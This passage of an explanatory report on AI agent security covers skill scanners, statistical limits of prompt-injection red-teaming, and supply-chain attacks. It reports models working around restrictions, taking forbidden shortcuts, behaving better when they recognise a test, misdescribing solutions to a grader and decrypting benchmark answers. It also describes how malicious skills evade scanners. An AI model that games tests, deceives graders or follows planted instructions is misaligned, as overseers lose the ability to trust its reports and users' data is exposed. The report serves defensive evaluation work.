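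Without a language model, Cisco's scanner detected 91% of malicious skills in this test, with a false positive rate of 55%. In the larger test, it detected 36%, with a false positive rate of 10%. The threshold probably explains much of the difference, because Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if the scanner raised any alert, and the median skill in both groups had exactly one. The two tests also used different versions of the scanner and different mixtures of skills.

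Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner had opposite effects in the two tests. Detection rose from 36% to 93% when Guo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Truong-Le and colleagues used Qwen3:8B, a small open model, and got fewer detections and more false alarms. The scanner's detection rate therefore depends on the settings, the model and the threshold, and a "Pass" may be reported without any of these details.

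The smaller test included only 60 harmless skills, so the true false positive rate of Cisco's default scanner could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 67%. Two thirds of the harmless skills in the collection came from a public list that the researchers had not checked for security, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been justified. When Mecca and colleagues scanned 130 skills that another project had labeled normal, their scanner reported 87 problems, and a majority of human reviewers confirmed 74 of them. These were weaknesses that an attacker could use, though none looked like a deliberate attack. Whether such a flag is a false alarm depends on whether the scanner is meant to find malicious skills or unsafe ones.

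A scanner that learns from examples can also fail on skills from a new source. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined public collections into a set of 9,740 skills and trained simple programs to recognize malicious ones by their wording. When they divided the skills at random into training and test sets, the best program scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance on malicious and harmless skills. Its score fell to 0.67 on skills from sources it had not seen. The program still found 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones.

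The program may have learned to recognize the collections rather than the attacks. Six of the eleven collections that supplied malicious skills contributed no harmless ones, so anything typical of those collections, even their formatting, would have helped it predict the label. A vendor that trains and tests its scanner on skills from the same sources could in good faith report an excellent detection rate for a scanner that works poorly on the skills its customers use.

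### Flagging a bad skill for the right reason

These tests count a malicious skill as detected if the scanner flags it for any reason. Mecca and colleagues also checked whether the scanner had found the actual attack. They used 345 skills with a known malicious change in each, and measured both how often a scanner reported any problem and how often at least one of its findings concerned the planted change. The results below are for the 165 skills that came from an existing benchmark, Skill-Inject:

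| Scanner | Reported any problem | Identified the planted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, without a language model | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| SkillSpector, without a language model | 80.0% | 29.7–31.5% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.8% | 47.3–85.5% |
| Cisco, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 78.8–79.4% |
| SkillSpector, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| SkillSecurer, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% |

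The results are given as ranges because some findings were too vague to match to the planted attack with certainty. SkillSpector without a language model flagged 80% of the skills but identified the attack in only about 30%. In the other flagged skills, it found something else, such as a risky feature of the original skill.

The reason for a flag matters when a company fixes flagged skills instead of rejecting them. If a scanner flags the parcel skill only for not listing its permissions, an employee may add the list and scan again. The skill then passes, even if it still contains a planted instruction.

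A flag unrelated to the attack would still keep a malicious skill out of a marketplace that rejects every flagged skill. But the scanner would presumably flag the clean version too, so its high detection rate partly reflects a tendency to flag skills whether or not they are malicious. With Claude Sonnet 5, Cisco's scanner produced 673 findings on the 165 skills, many of them about general matters such as missing permission lists and incomplete descriptions. Mecca and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark found false positive rates of 42% for SkillSpector and 84% for Cisco's scanner on skills that were probably benign.

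SkillSecurer's perfect score should be treated with some caution because Mecca and colleagues were testing their own scanner. They generated the other 180 test skills from 20 in which SkillSecurer had found no problems, which gave it an advantage over the other scanners. They also scored the other scanners' findings by a different procedure. The result on the 165 skills in the table is more convincing because those skills came from an independent source. The score also depends on the language model SkillSecurer uses. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, it identified 97% of the attacks in the 165 skills and 92% in the other 180.

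### How much a pass lowers the risk

Bayes' rule combines a scanner's error rates with the base rate to give the probability that a skill is malicious after it has passed. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then:

risk after a pass = *b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

Assume that 1% of skills are malicious, so that a collection of 10,000 contains 100 malicious skills and 9,900 harmless ones. Cisco's default scanner, with the rates from Truong-Le and colleagues' test, would pass 9 of the malicious skills and 4,455 of the harmless ones. The risk after a pass is 9 out of 4,464, or about 0.2%. The table compares this with two versions of the researchers' own system:

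| Scanner | Detection rate | False positive rate | Skills flagged | Risk after a flag | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, default settings | 91% | 55% | 5,536 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Experimental system, text and pattern matches | 35% | 5% | 530 | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Experimental system, with sandbox records as well | 85% | 8% | 877 | 9.7% | 0.2% |

A pass from Cisco's scanner cuts the risk to about a fifth of its original level, but the company would have to reject or investigate more than half of all skills to get that benefit. Without sandbox records, the experimental system flags only about one skill in twenty, and a pass lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.7%. With sandbox records, the system flags a manageable number of skills and the risk after a pass is low, but the company has to run every skill.

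How much a pass changes the risk that a skill is malicious depends on the ratio (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), the pass rate for malicious skills divided by the pass rate for harmless ones. At a ratio of 1, a pass would leave that risk unchanged. The ratio for Cisco's scanner is 0.09/0.45, or 0.2. For Skill Security Scan, it is about 1.16 on Guo and colleagues' figures, so a pass would raise the risk from 1% to nearly 1.2%.

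The total risk grows with the number of skills a company installs. If it chooses 30 at random without scanning them, the chance that at least one is malicious is 26%. That chance falls to about 19% if all 30 have passed the scanner with 35% detection, and to about 6% if they have passed Cisco's. These figures cover only skills that are malicious by themselves, not any danger from combining harmless ones.

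The base rate of malicious skills is uncertain. ClawHub's automated review rated 0.3% of the skills in Koc and colleagues' data malicious. Guo and colleagues cite a Snyk investigation that confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984 (1.9%), and Koc and colleagues cite another investigation that found 341 among 2,857 (12%). If the base rate were 12%, a skill that passed Cisco's default scanner would still have a 2.7% chance of being malicious, which is higher than the 1% chance for an unscanned skill if the base rate were 1%.

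The calculation also assumes that future malicious skills will be as easy to detect as the tested ones. Truong-Le and colleagues did not test skills designed to evade their system. An attacker can download an open-source scanner and revise a skill until it passes. Attackers can also put the harmful part where the scanner doesn't look, or add it after the review. New attempts take little effort. Zhao and colleagues calculated that ten tools and ten resources would be enough to generate more than a million different servers. If attackers revised their skills until they passed Cisco's default scanner 45% of the time, as harmless skills do, the risk after a pass would still be 1%.

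## Testing an agent's behaviour: what a run of clean trials shows

A scan of the refund skill's files can't reveal how the mail agent will respond to a stranger's hostile message. To find out, developers send the agent attacks and record what it does. If the agent resists every attack, they can use the number of trials to estimate an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail in future, but only under conditions that real tests often don't meet.

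### How an automated test works

To test the mail agent, a developer could fill a copy of the mailbox with invented customers and invoices, add the stranger's message, and have a program check whether the agent forwarded any invoices. After each trial, the developer would reset the mailbox and try another message.

The test needs attacks, an isolated environment and a judge that decides whether each attack succeeded. Open-source tools divide the work in much the same way. In NVIDIA's garak, "probes" send the attacks and "detectors" examine the replies. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a model tasks from a dataset and passes the results to a "scorer".

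Some tests use a fixed library of attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, built its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark from attacks submitted to public competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report published with the model in September, describes a test that used a version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan had selected attacks that worked on several models.

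Other tests generate attacks automatically. Gray Swan's Shade program combines automated search with suggestions from people and learns from earlier attempts which attacks work.

The judge may be an ordinary program or a language model. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, a program in each environment checks whether the injection succeeded. For conduct that is harder to define, such as misleading the user, developers often have a language model read the record and score the agent's behaviour.

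### The limit after zero failures

If an agent fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that fails 1% of the time would get through 100 trials without a failure 37% of the time, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence against a failure rate of 1%.

By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if it would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of:

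(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. After *n* clean trials, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence:

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 exposures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
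| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But a developer who has seen 1,000 clean trials can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 30 failures in 10,000 exposures. For 99% confidence, the limit rises to about 4.6/*n*.

An exposure here is an occasion when the agent reads an attack, to match tests such as Anthropic's, which used browser environments chosen so that the model always encountered one. If one message in 1,000 contained an attack, the mail agent would have to read ten million messages to have 10,000 exposures.

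Attackers can use the same arithmetic. Anthropic points out that someone can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarizes those inboxes. If a thousand agents each had an independent 0.3% chance of obeying the email, the attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate that seems tolerable to a company with one agent may therefore be high enough for an attack on many agents to succeed.

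The 3/*n* limit holds only if the trials are independent and resemble what the agent will meet in use. The agent must also behave the same way outside the test, the judge must recognize every failure, and attackers must not adapt to the defense. Even then, showing that failures are very rare takes a great many trials.

### Demonstrating very high reliability

Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million exposures takes about three million clean trials. Aircraft and nuclear reactor engineers, who need much lower failure rates, met this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at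 once, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for critical software are often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often at or beyond the limit of what they can demonstrate. A system may therefore be as reliable as its owner needs even though no feasible test could prove it.

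A Bayesian calculation, which updates a starting assumption about the failure rate using the test results, shows how slowly the evidence accumulates. Suppose every failure rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely before testing. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or just over half. After 1,000 clean trials, the chance of 10,000 more without a failure is only about 9%. The starting assumption is pessimistic for a carefully built agent. A developer with good independent reasons to expect a low failure rate could justify more confidence, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the test.

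Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), concluded that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Ashmore, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), argued that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

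Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If their system took one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take about 1.3 years instead of 1.1 million. They doubted this would help much with the real-time systems they had in mind, because systems that receive inputs slowly usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to judge every output.

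The mail agent is closer to this exception than an aircraft is, because a company can run a thousand copies of it at once. At one minute and five cents per trial, three million trials would take about 50 hours and cost $150,000. That is a lot for a mail agent, but a large AI developer could afford it. It would be harder to supply three million realistic attacks and judge the results correctly.

Some known failures are rare enough to escape an ordinary test. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions to complete a task in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. If a behavior occurs in 0.01% of trials, a test with 1,000 trials has about a 90% chance of missing it. Anthropic also discussed behaviors so rare that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well", which it considers an inherent limitation of this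 kind of testing.

### Success after repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, so some developers report how often attacks succeed within a given number of attempts. Anthropic's September system card gives these results for Gray Swan's benchmark:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
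| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Opus 5 about one time in twenty, though the first column alone can make the model look practically immune. Models from other developers did worse. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the most resistant of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of them.

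The success rate for one attempt often isn't enough to calculate the rate for many, because attempts often aren't independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. They were lower probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others, so an attacker either succeeds fairly soon or keeps failing.

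This favours the defender, because repeated attempts help the attacker less than they would if the attempts were independent. But it also means that repeating a clean trial adds less evidence than the 3/*n* rule implies.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives an extreme example. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. With extended reasoning switched on, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. All the successes were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

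A developer who chose seven of those scenarios at random would have left out the vulnerable one half the time, and would then have seen 1,400 clean trials. The 3/*n* rule would have put the failure rate below 0.21%, although the average over all 14 scenarios was 0.54%. A rule that should be wrong at most 5% of the time would have been wrong in half of all such tests.

A more cautious developer would count scenarios instead of attempts. In the September browser test, Fable 5.1 faced 110 scenarios with ten attack attempts in each, and all 1,100 attempts failed with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. That result gives a 95% upper limit of 0.27% on the success rate per attempt, but one of about 2.7% on the share of similar scenarios that are vulnerable to an attacker with ten attempts. The second limit is weaker, but it doesn't depend on treating ten attempts in one scenario as ten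 separate pieces of evidence.

Even that calculation assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations the agent will face, but Anthropic's team selected them by hand. If several scenarios are variations on one idea, the number of independent scenarios is smaller still.

A language model's responses to the same message also vary. Sending one hostile email to the mail agent 1,000 times measures this variation well, but it shows almost nothing about how the agent would treat a different email.

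### Whether the test resembles real use

A test covers only the attacks and settings it includes, and changing either can change the result a great deal. In July, attackers' success rate against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. By September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rates for the same model were 0.4% and 4.8%.

Anthropic had also changed the test so that an older model answered some requests, as happens in its products. This change did not make attacks more successful in the results for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, so the new attacks and scenarios probably explain most of the increase.

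The kind of task matters even more. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which would put its failure rate below 1.5% by the 3/*n* rule. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. A company that relied on the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk to an agent that uses a graphical interface.

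Averages can hide the same problem. Fable 5.1's overall figure of 1.0% within 15 attempts combines 4.1% for operating a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for using tools. The mail agent mostly uses tools, so the 0.0% figure is the most relevant to it, if reading and answering customers' mail resembles the benchmark's tool tasks.

Different developers' figures are also not necessarily comparable. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with a 31.5% success rate for attacks on one of Anthropic's models. OpenAI's score covers known attacks in one kind of setting, whereas Anthropic's attacker adjusted its approach in 129 browser environments. OpenAI's apparent attack success rate of 3.7% (1 minus 0.963) may therefore be lower simply because its test was easier.

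Testers can also get the settings wrong. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier tests of Claude models "without thinking", meaning without extended reasoning, had left it on. For Opus 5 operating a computer, the July system card reported a success rate of 0.39% without thinking. The corrected September figure was 3.57%, although the change in how Anthropic handled some requests may account for part of the difference. Until the correction, a company that switched off extended reasoning to save money would have relied on results from tests that had it on.

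Attackers can change their methods too. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade that broke nearly every coding scenario, including many that had withstood the earlier version. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because real attackers usually can't practice on the exact scenario and risk detection if they try repeatedly. That is a fair reason not to treat the stronger version's success rate as a forecast. But the 3/*n* limit still applies only to the attacks in the test, and a determined attacker will look for others.

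### Models that recognize a test

Even a realistic set of attacks may make an agent look safer than it is if the agent behaves better when it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they read prompts from tests and from ordinary use. In every model, a simple statistical classifier could partly separate the two kinds of prompt using this activity. Given one prompt of each kind, it would correctly identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

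This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt comes from a test, but not that they act on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, in which Claude Opus 4.6 did act on such information. It worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, so its score in those cases did not measure its ability to search.

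Recognition can also affect whether a model follows the rules. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, placed models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior:

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
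|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The extra line barely affected the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four fifths. If the mail agent reacted like the newer model, a test it recognized would understate its failure rate by a factor of about five. Running more trials would only measure the lower rate more precisely.

This small experiment used one environment, which peralice chose because an earlier comparison suggested it would be revealing. The post calls the findings very tentative. Telling a model that it is in a test is also different from letting it work this out itself. Across a wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The newer model may be more honest, better at recognizing tests, or both.

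In June 2026, Anthropic described test recognition in its model Claude Mythos 5 as significant and noted that the model did not always put it into words. A developer therefore can't rely on searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

Later audits also examined the models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to suggest that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

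Those percentages don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. A model might be more careful because it suspects someone is watching. It might also take more risks because it believes nothing in the environment is real, and the test would then overstate the danger.

Developers can measure part of the effect by running the same scenario with and without clues that it is a test, as peralice did. They can also compare test results with records of ordinary use, although failures in those records are harder to find and may involve customers' private data. A clean test is more convincing if neither comparison shows a difference, but a model could still respond to clues that the developer hasn't noticed.

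### Errors by the judge

A trial counts as clean when the judge reports no failure, so missed failures make the agent look safer. If the judge detects only a share *s* of failures, the chance of a reported failure in each trial is *s* × *p*, and the limit after *n* apparently clean trials rises to 3/(*s* × *n*). If the judge misses half of all failures, 1,000 apparently clean trials rule out only failure rates above 0.6%.

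The correction assumes that the judge misses failures at random, but it may miss one kind every time. If the mail agent's judge checks only for messages to the attacker's address, it would miss every case where the agent copied another customer's invoice into an ordinary reply. No number of clean trials would then put an upper bound on the rate of that failure.

Language-model judges can handle more varied behaviour, but they introduce other errors. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded records slightly more leniently when told that a Claude model had written them. This bias favours a developer that uses its own model to judge its own agent.

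People who check an automated grader's verdicts can also make mistakes. While reviewing runs that a grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong because Fable 5.2's explanations were convincing. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. A hurried reviewer would have overruled a correct verdict and recorded the runs as clean.

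A developer can estimate a judge's detection rate by inserting known failures into a sample of records and counting how many the judge reports. Like a scanner's detection rate, this estimate applies only to failures similar to the ones tested.

### What behavior tests do well

Many of these difficulties weaken only the conclusions drawn from a clean run. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, even if the trials aren't independent or the attacks aren't typical, as long as the judge scored it correctly and an attacker could create the same conditions. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with its strongest browser safeguards, one attempt out of 1,290 succeeded in each of two configurations. Those successes are weak evidence of how often the safeguards would fail in practice, but they show that an attack can get past them.

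Tests are also useful for comparing versions of an agent. Without the extra safeguards, attacks in the same 129 browser environments succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% of the time against Opus 5, both with extended reasoning. Unrealistic environments may distort both figures, but a difference that large probably reflects a real improvement in resisting these attacks.

Small differences between results need more careful interpretation. In the September computer-use test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. If the two models were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. Anthropic rightly treats the results as indistinguishable.

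Comparisons can also favor newer models. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against the latest ones, so its attacks may fit the older models' weaknesses better. For the same reason, models that competitors had attacked directly tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, and Anthropic leaves them out of its comparisons.

A fixed test also stops being useful for comparing models once they all do well on it. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

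Perhaps the most practical use of automated tests is to catch known failures that return. Once a message with a hidden instruction has fooled the mail agent, the company can add it to its library and rerun that test whenever the model, the instructions or a skill changes. A few trials are often enough. In the ten browser scenarios where Fable 5.1 failed without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29 of 100 attempts. If a returning failure occurred at that rate, ten independent trials would have about a 97% chance of revealing it.

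## Validity: which version and which combination a pass covers

A pass applies to the agent the scanner examined, and the company may be running a different one a week later. The validity of a pass is the set of versions, settings, permissions and times for which its result still holds. For the mail agent, a pass might be valid for version 1.2 of the refund skill, used with one mail server by an agent that can read invoices but needs approval to send anything. Changing any of these can invalidate the pass, even if the scanner's report was correct when it was issued.

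The tool server postmark-mcp, which sends email, was published on the public package registry npm in 2025. According to Postmark, the email company whose name the publisher had used without permission, the publisher built trust over 15 versions before version 1.0.16 began secretly copying emails to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. A correct pass for version 1.0.15 would not have covered version 1.0.16, and the record of good versions went back just two days.

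### What can change after a scan

A company can detect some changes with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one comma in the refund skill changes its hash. The company can record the hash when the skill passes and compare it with the file's current hash before each use. A match shows the file is the one the scanner examined, but not that it is safe.

| What changes | Example | Does a hash reveal it? |
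|---|---|---|
| Skill | The publisher releases a new version | Yes |
| Tool server on the company's machine | An update adds a line of code | Yes, if the hashes cover every package the server loads |
| Tool server on the internet | Its operator changes the code | No, because the company doesn't have the files |
| Model | The supplier changes the model behind the same name | Only if the company runs its own copy |
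| System prompt (the company's standing instructions) | An employee adds "always be as helpful as possible" | Yes, if the company hashes the text |
| Remote content | Someone edits a web page that a skill reads | Not from the skill's own hash |
| Stored memory | The agent saves a note from a stranger's message | Yes, but memory also changes in ordinary use |
| Permissions | The company lets the agent send mail without approval | Only if they are in a settings file that the company hashes |

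The second row is easy to get wrong because tool servers usually load packages that other people wrote. If the mail server is set to load the latest version of a package, it may run new code tomorrow even though the hashes of its own files stay the same.

A pass can also lapse even if the agent hasn't changed. If researchers discover a flaw in a package that the refund script uses, a scanner with updated rules may fail the same files that passed yesterday.

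### An unchanged skill with new instructions or permissions

Suppose the refund skill tells the agent to read the current refund rules on a supplier's web page. On the day of the scan, the page contains only the rules. A month later, someone who has taken control of the page adds an instruction to send each customer's invoice to an outside address. The skill's hash is unchanged, and a second scan of its files would also pass. In June 2026, the security firm AIR used this gap with a harmless test skill. The skill passed every scanner the firm tried and, by AIR's own count, reached about 26,000 agents (The Hacker News, 2026).

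The company could store a reviewed copy of the rules inside the skill, or hash the page and stop the skill whenever the page changes. Either would work for refund rules that change twice a year, but not for a parcel's delivery status, which is useful only if it is current.

A change in permissions can have the same effect, even when no attacker is involved. Suppose the refund skill's instructions are to attach any document the customer asks for. This is harmless while the agent can open only a folder of product manuals. Later, the company gives the agent access to its invoices to check purchase dates. Now a stranger who asks for someone else's invoice may receive it, although the skill is identical to the one that passed. A scan of only the skill's files could not have determined which folders the agent would be able to open.

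### When every part passes

Suppose the company installs two more skills. The first looks up how the company settled similar complaints and puts those cases in the agent's working notes, so customers get consistent answers. The second adds the working notes to each reply, so customers can see the reasons for a decision. Each skill is sensible and could pass a scan on its own, but together they send one customer's complaint to another.

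A malicious publisher could design skills that each pass a scanner alone but do harm together. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) collects 213 such test cases.

A manager who relies on separate scans is therefore making an invalid inference:

1. Every part of the agent passed.
2. Therefore, the whole agent passes.

The inference from parts to whole works for some properties. If none of the agent's files is on a list of known malware, the agent contains no file on that list. But whether the agent sends one customer's data to another customer depends on how it uses the parts together, so it isn't a property of any single file.

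The conclusion follows if we add the missing premise that the agent can do harm with these parts only if at least one of them would have failed its own scan. That premise is false in the example, because the harm comes from the way the notes pass between two acceptable skills.

The company can make the premise more plausible by limiting how the parts interact. It could give each skill its own working notes, or put a check outside the model that blocks any reply containing another customer's details. That check would prevent this leak whichever skills the agent had installed, provided it detected the details. It would not prevent other harms, such as two skills together approving the same refund twice.

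Testing every combination isn't feasible. Thirty skills form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three, and more than a billion groups of two or more. The company could instead scan and test the full set it has installed, but that pass would lapse whenever any skill changed. If each of the 30 skills changed once a month, the set would change about once a day.

### When the scanner is the compromised component

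A scanner is also a component, and it often has wide access because it has to read whatever it checks. In March 2026, attackers exploited this by compromising Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of a component that runs Trivy in automated workflows. A version tag is a label that developers use to request a particular release, but someone with enough access can point it at different code. Developers who requested an old version therefore received malicious code under the same label. That code collected passwords and access keys before the normal scan began, so the workflow appeared to finish as usual.

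One of the affected projects was LiteLLM, a software library that lets programs use many language models through a single interface. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explain that its release process ran Trivy without specifying a version (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The scan shared an environment with the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, and they believe the attackers got those credentials through the compromised scanner. On 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.

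The attackers uploaded the packages directly, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that its source code was unaffected. Even a perfect scan of that source code would have passed, while users who installed the latest package received malware. A pass has to cover the files people install, not just the source code they were supposed to be built from.

LiteLLM reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time is more plausible, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate of about 1,700 a minute for all versions. The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the incident affected 2,500 organizations. SC Media notes in *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) that the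 figure estimates exposure and still needs independent verification.

None of these accounts reports that the compromised Trivy gave false passes. The known harm came from what the scanner could read. But attackers who control a scanner could also make it omit findings, and the resulting pass would look like any other. Relying on a pass therefore also means assuming that the scanner that ran was the one its users meant to run.

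Companies can keep scanning and still protect themselves by pinning the scanner to a specific hash and running it where it cannot reach publishing credentials. After the attack, LiteLLM began separating its security scans from its releases and replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones.

### Rescanning and pinning

A company can keep its passes current by rescanning on a schedule, rescanning after every change, or pinning, which means fixing each component at an exact version until someone decides to update it.

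Scheduled scans can apply new rules to old files, so they may catch a flaw that nobody knew about at the first scan. They are also affordable. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about 0.2 to 1 cent to check each skill against its software project, so rechecking all 86,800 skills that skills.sh offered in March would cost roughly $180 to $840. But a change stays unexamined until the next scan, an average of 12 hours on a daily schedule. Both malicious versions of LiteLLM ran their malware during installation, according to PyPI, so a scan that evening would have been too late to protect the company's passwords.

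Scanning each new version before installing it closes that gap, if the scanner recognizes the problem. With 30 changes a month and a false positive rate of 10%, the company would also have to investigate about three false alarms a month. This method needs something to trigger the scan. The discovery of a flaw in files that haven't changed doesn't trigger one, and an edited web page or a change in a hosted model may not either.

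Pinning prevents unwanted updates. PyPI estimated from download counts that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations had been fetching the latest version automatically. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run package with pinned components, were not affected by the March attack.

In October, however, attackers took over LiteLLM's official release process and published a malicious version 1.107.0 as a container image as well as on PyPI. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company had accidentally made public in May and never revoked. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule earlier that week. The attackers used one stolen login to start the release and another to approve it. Insisting on an official release would not have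 protected customers from this version. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that all previous versions were unaffected, so customers who had pinned one of those were safe.

A less strict form of pinning is a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore any version published in, say, the last three days. The three attacks show how much depends on the time before someone notices:

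| | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 | postmark-mcp, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the malicious version was on the registry | 2 h 32 min | About 1 h 43 min | Up to about 8 days |
| Chance that one daily scan at a random hour fell in that time | 11% | 7% | Near certain |
| Would a three-day cooldown have kept it out? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Would pinning the previous version have kept it out? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

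The last column relies on Snyk's timeline, which shows that the package was no longer on npm by 25 September. The cooldown works only if someone else finds the malware first. Outside researchers regularly scan new PyPI packages, and 13 users reported the March versions, but a little-used tool server attracts much less attention.

A company that pins a version also keeps its flaws. A mail server pinned in January doesn't receive a security fix published in February until someone approves the update. PyPI therefore recommends combining cooldowns with scans for known flaws, and two common update tools skip the cooldown for security fixes by default.

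Pinning also has to fix the contents, not just the name, as Trivy's users learned when the version tags moved. Rosie, a skill installer from the software project Astro, records the hash of each skill's source and warns if a pinned tag later leads to different content. It doesn't block the update, because the new content may be a legitimate fix, so someone has to act on the warning. Even a version number on PyPI used to be an incomplete pin, because a publisher could add files to an old release at any time. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to an announcement that Willison (2026) quotes in July. PyPI knew of no attack that had exploited the earlier policy.

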